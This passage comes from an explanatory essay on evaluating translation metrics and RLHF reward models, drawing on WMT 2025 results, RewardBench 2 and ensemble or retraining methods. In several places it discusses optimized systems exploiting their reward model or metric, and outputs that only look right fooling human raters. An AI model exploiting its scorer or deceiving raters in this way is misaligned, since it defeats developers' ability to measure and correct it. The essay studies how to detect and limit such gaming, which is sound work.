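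For its 2025 competition, WMT collected human ratings in 16 language pairs, with around 20 systems in each. In 14 of the pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. Each translation in these pairs received two such ratings, so one source text needed about 40 ratings per pair. The second set of ratings arrived too late for the organizers' full analysis of the metrics.

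To save money, the organizers had annotators rate only the half of the source texts that the systems had translated most differently. A chatbot developer could similarly send raters the prompts on which the base policy and the optimized policy differ most. This would make it easier to tell which policy is better but would exaggerate the average difference between them.

Automatic scores can reduce the cost further without replacing the raters. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, combine a few human ratings with many metric scores. Suppose two systems have both answered L inputs that people rated and U inputs that they didn't. Write Δh for the difference between the systems' human scores on one input, and Δm for the difference between their metric scores. The estimate of the true difference is

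$$\hat\delta=\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}}\Delta m+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}}\big(\Delta h-\lambda\,\Delta m\big)$$

where λ sets how much weight the metric gets. Say the metric puts an optimized system 8 points ahead on the unrated inputs. On the rated ones, it puts the system 7.5 points ahead, but people put it only 1 point ahead. With λ = 1, the estimate is 8 + 1 − 7.5 = 1.5 points. The rated inputs show how much the metric exaggerates, and the formula subtracts it. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however poor the metric.

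Combining metric scores with human ratings helps because metric scores alone can give false confidence. The researchers computed 95% confidence intervals for the difference between translation systems using GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model for a score. These intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With human ratings added, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on human ratings alone.

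When there are many unrated inputs, the share of ratings saved is roughly the squared correlation between Δh and Δm. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25%, and one of 0.2 saves 4%. Overoptimization probably lowers the correlation, so a developer would save the fewest ratings when the reward model is least reliable. The estimate would still be unbiased. The raters must see outputs from the optimized system, because a correction learned from other systems would miss the ways this one exploits the reward model.

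### An open contest for scorers

WMT also uses its ratings to test the metrics. The 2025 contest compared 48 metrics, including general language models that the organizers prompted for scores. The table shows how well some of these metrics agreed with the raters about which system was better and which translation of a single text was better. The averages cover the 14 language pairs with reference translations.

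| Scorer | Whole systems | Single texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel, source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

BLEU did better than COMET-22 and the newest MetricX, three years after the contest's organizers had told researchers to stop using it. Lavie and colleagues can't fully explain the reversal. They suggest harder and longer texts and a wider range of languages as possible causes, and they ruled out a recent change in how the contest measures agreement on whole systems.

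Systems that optimize for metrics seem to be part of the explanation. When the organizers analyzed such systems, they repeated the comparison on a selected set of entries. COMET-22's agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25's from 0.711 to 0.756, while BLEU's hardly changed. But COMET-22 still only matched BLEU, so optimization can't be the whole explanation.

The two Sentinel metrics deliberately lack essential information, since one uses only the translation and the other only the source. If such a metric does well, the test is too easy or rewards the wrong thing. Both did badly here, as they should, but the translation-only metric still beat CometKiwi-22, which uses both texts.

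Reward-model developers could copy this check with little effort by training a scorer that is given the response but not the prompt. If Li and colleagues' subtitle reward model had only learned to recognize which model wrote each translation, a scorer given only the translations might have been nearly as accurate, and that result would have exposed the problem before training.

Outside teams also contribute challenge sets, which are tests designed to expose a suspected weakness. In 2025, these showed that metrics could still give high scores to fluent text unrelated to the source. WMT invited new ones for 2026. Challenge sets are an easy way to look for exploits, but each finds only a weakness that somebody has thought of.

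### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy's quality?

An ordinary metrics contest can't show how well a metric will work once systems are optimized against it, as the ranking version of METEOR demonstrated. Reward-model benchmarks have the same limitation, and several groups have tried to measure how much it matters.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would get 25%. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results but were a less reliable guide to PPO results. Even a reward model that scored well on the benchmark could produce a much worse policy if it came from a different family of language models than the policy did.

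Developers have reason to build the reward model from the same model family as the policy, but they should check the policy with a measure from a different family, because language-model judges tend to favor their own family's outputs.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used synthetic preferences and found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained against it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) suggests a possible reason. Benchmarks contain responses from many models, but during training the reward model scores only the current policy's responses. If these are very different from the benchmark's, accuracy on the benchmark can be misleading.

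Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and accuracy measures whether that order is right. Developers can therefore trust a benchmark more if they plan to use best-of-n than if they plan to use reinforcement learning.

The most direct test is to optimize a policy against each reward model and have people judge the results, as WMT did with its tunable metrics task in 2011. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this on a crowdsourced platform, then looked for cheaper tests that predicted the outcome. They call full training runs prohibitively expensive for routine use, but a yearly contest could still afford a few, starting each from the same policy and using one of the leading entries as the reward.

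### Retraining the scorer on its mistakes

After raters judge an optimized system's outputs, developers can add those ratings to the scorer's training data. Translation researchers do this slowly. Google entered MetricX-25 in the 2025 contest (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025), but the WMT ratings used to train it ended in 2023, according to Lavie and colleagues.

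Faster retraining could help in RLHF. The gain of βd log k that Gao and colleagues estimated for k successive reward models comes from applying their fitted curve to k rounds of length d/k:

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta\,d\log k$$

In the earlier example of a 20-nat run, each doubling of k adds about 1.2 points, so each further gain of that size requires twice as many new reward models as the last. Retraining also leaves α unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the gap caused by ordinary noise in the reward model.

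The assumption that α and β stay the same in every round can't hold indefinitely. If it did, the developer could stop each round at its peak and gain another 1.8 points every time, without limit. The easiest improvements will probably come in the first rounds, leaving smaller gains for later ones. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

Kovacs and colleagues considered retraining a metric on human ratings of the translations it had selected. They thought this would be slow and costly, and that the retrained metric might work only for that translation system and selection method. They suggested adversarial training instead, in which another model searches for outputs that the metric scores wrongly, but they didn't try it.

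Developers can avoid the expense of raters by damaging good outputs themselves and training the scorer to give them low scores. When Amrhein and Sennrich did this with wrong numbers and names, COMET got better at detecting those errors, but the training didn't eliminate the problem. RewardBench 2 includes similar material for testing chatbots' reward models, such as answers from a language model instructed to make subtle factual errors. Like challenge sets, constructed failures cover only known weaknesses, and developers need to keep some out of training to check that the repair worked.

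### Combining scorers

Combining metrics is the only one of these practices that raters have found to improve the output itself. The best combination in Kovacs and colleagues' study ranked the 128 candidate translations by each metric and selected the one with the best average rank. It produced significantly better translations than greedy decoding and was the best method in five of the six language pairs.

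Ranks are useful for reward models too, because a bad response that gets an enormous score from one model still only gets first place from that model. Ranking responses within each prompt also removes the need to put different models' scores on the same scale. Kovacs and colleagues also tried a stricter version that judges each candidate by its worst rank, so a low rank from one scorer is enough to keep it from being chosen.

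How much a combination helps depends on how different the scorers' errors are. If each of m scorers has errors with variance v, and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Averaging ten scorers reduces the variance of the error by 90% if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but by only 45% if ρ = 0.5. At that correlation, no number of scorers can reduce it by more than half. Reward models trained on the same preferences that differ only in their random starting point would share any error that comes from the preferences.

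The best combination in the human evaluation used a varied set of metrics, including MetricX, COMET, BLEURT and several word-overlap metrics. Another combined only MetricX and its QE version. For Chinese–English, this pair produced more errors than greedy decoding in all three kinds of text, while the varied combination did so in one. Each of these differences is too small to be conclusive. But in the earlier online order example, the MetricX pair selected a translation with a major accuracy error, while the varied combination selected one without any.

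Combining scorers takes more computing power. Kovacs and colleagues reduced the computation by using QE metrics to narrow 128 candidates to 32 before MBR decoding, which cut the number of comparisons per reference-based metric from 16,384 to 1,024. A more serious problem is that every scorer in the combination becomes unsuitable for evaluation, so a developer who optimizes all the good metrics has only human raters left to check the result.

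### Saying which metric a system optimized

Disclosing which metrics a system optimized takes almost no effort, and other researchers need that information to interpret the scores. MintAdjust, Pombal and colleagues' method for correcting inflated scores, works only if the researcher knows which metric to correct. WMT's organizers also couldn't study how optimized systems affect metrics without knowing which systems had optimized which metrics.

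A useful disclosure must cover more than the final training stage, because a metric can influence a system by filtering its training data, supplying its reward or selecting its outputs. Gehrmann notes that developers commonly use metrics to produce training data for reward models but pay little attention to which metrics they use. A chatbot developer should therefore also name any model that labeled the preference data.

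Voluntary disclosure is incomplete. In the 2025 contest, entrants reported their own metrics' basic properties, but one team's entries list neither the type of method nor the underlying model. Developers may also not know the full history of a pretrained model if someone else filtered its training data. And readers learn from disclosure only that a score may be inflated, not by how much.

### The case against relying on these practices

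A sceptic could argue that most of these practices catch failures too late. WMT's raters see a system after training has finished, while He and colleagues' training loop could spread a rare error through a system's output within a few rounds. A translation company can easily withdraw a bad system, but a late discovery is much less useful if an AI system can do serious harm before anyone rates its outputs. Developers can retrain or combine scorers during training, but retraining helps only if someone has found the failure, and combining helps only if at least one scorer detects it.

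The practices also depend on people who can judge the output. If responses that only look right fool the raters, yearly ratings won't reveal it, and a reward model retrained on those ratings will learn the same mistake. Combining ratings with metric scores doesn't fix this, because the result is an unbiased estimate only of what raters would say.

Tasks with checkable answers partly address the objection that human raters can be fooled. *RewardBench 2*, for example, uses programs to check whether responses follow precise instructions. Developers can use such tasks to test whether their raters are being fooled, but raters may do worse on tasks where nobody can check the answer. The objection is therefore strongest for work that people can't evaluate, and it's a poor reason to skip human ratings of other work.

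### What translation could take from RLHF

Translation researchers could start by plotting human ratings against the trained system's KL divergence from the original system, instead of against training steps. To estimate it, they only need to sample outputs from the trained system and compare the probabilities the two systems give them.

For best-of-n, one set of ratings can produce a whole curve. Gao and colleagues used a method of this kind from the WebGPT project. Draw N candidates, rate them all, and sort them from the lowest metric score to the highest. If gᵢ is the human rating of candidate i, the expected rating of the best-of-n output is

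$$\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,g_i$$

The fraction is the probability that candidate i has the highest metric score in a random group of n. For the four tablet translations from the first section, this gives:

| n | Metric score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 75.3 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 81.0 | 46.3 |
| 4 | 82.0 | 30.0 |

Rating 64 candidates for each of 100 sentences would take 6,400 ratings and show the curve for every n up to 64.

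Translation researchers could also copy the synthetic experiment. They could treat a large metric as the gold standard, train smaller metrics on its scores, and measure how the peak moves with their size and the amount of training data. This would need no raters, but it would not reveal any error that the large metric shares with the small ones.

The "Ties" test in *RewardBench 2* is also worth borrowing. It uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Most sentences have several good translations, so a metric that fails this test could push a system toward one favored wording rather than fewer mistakes.
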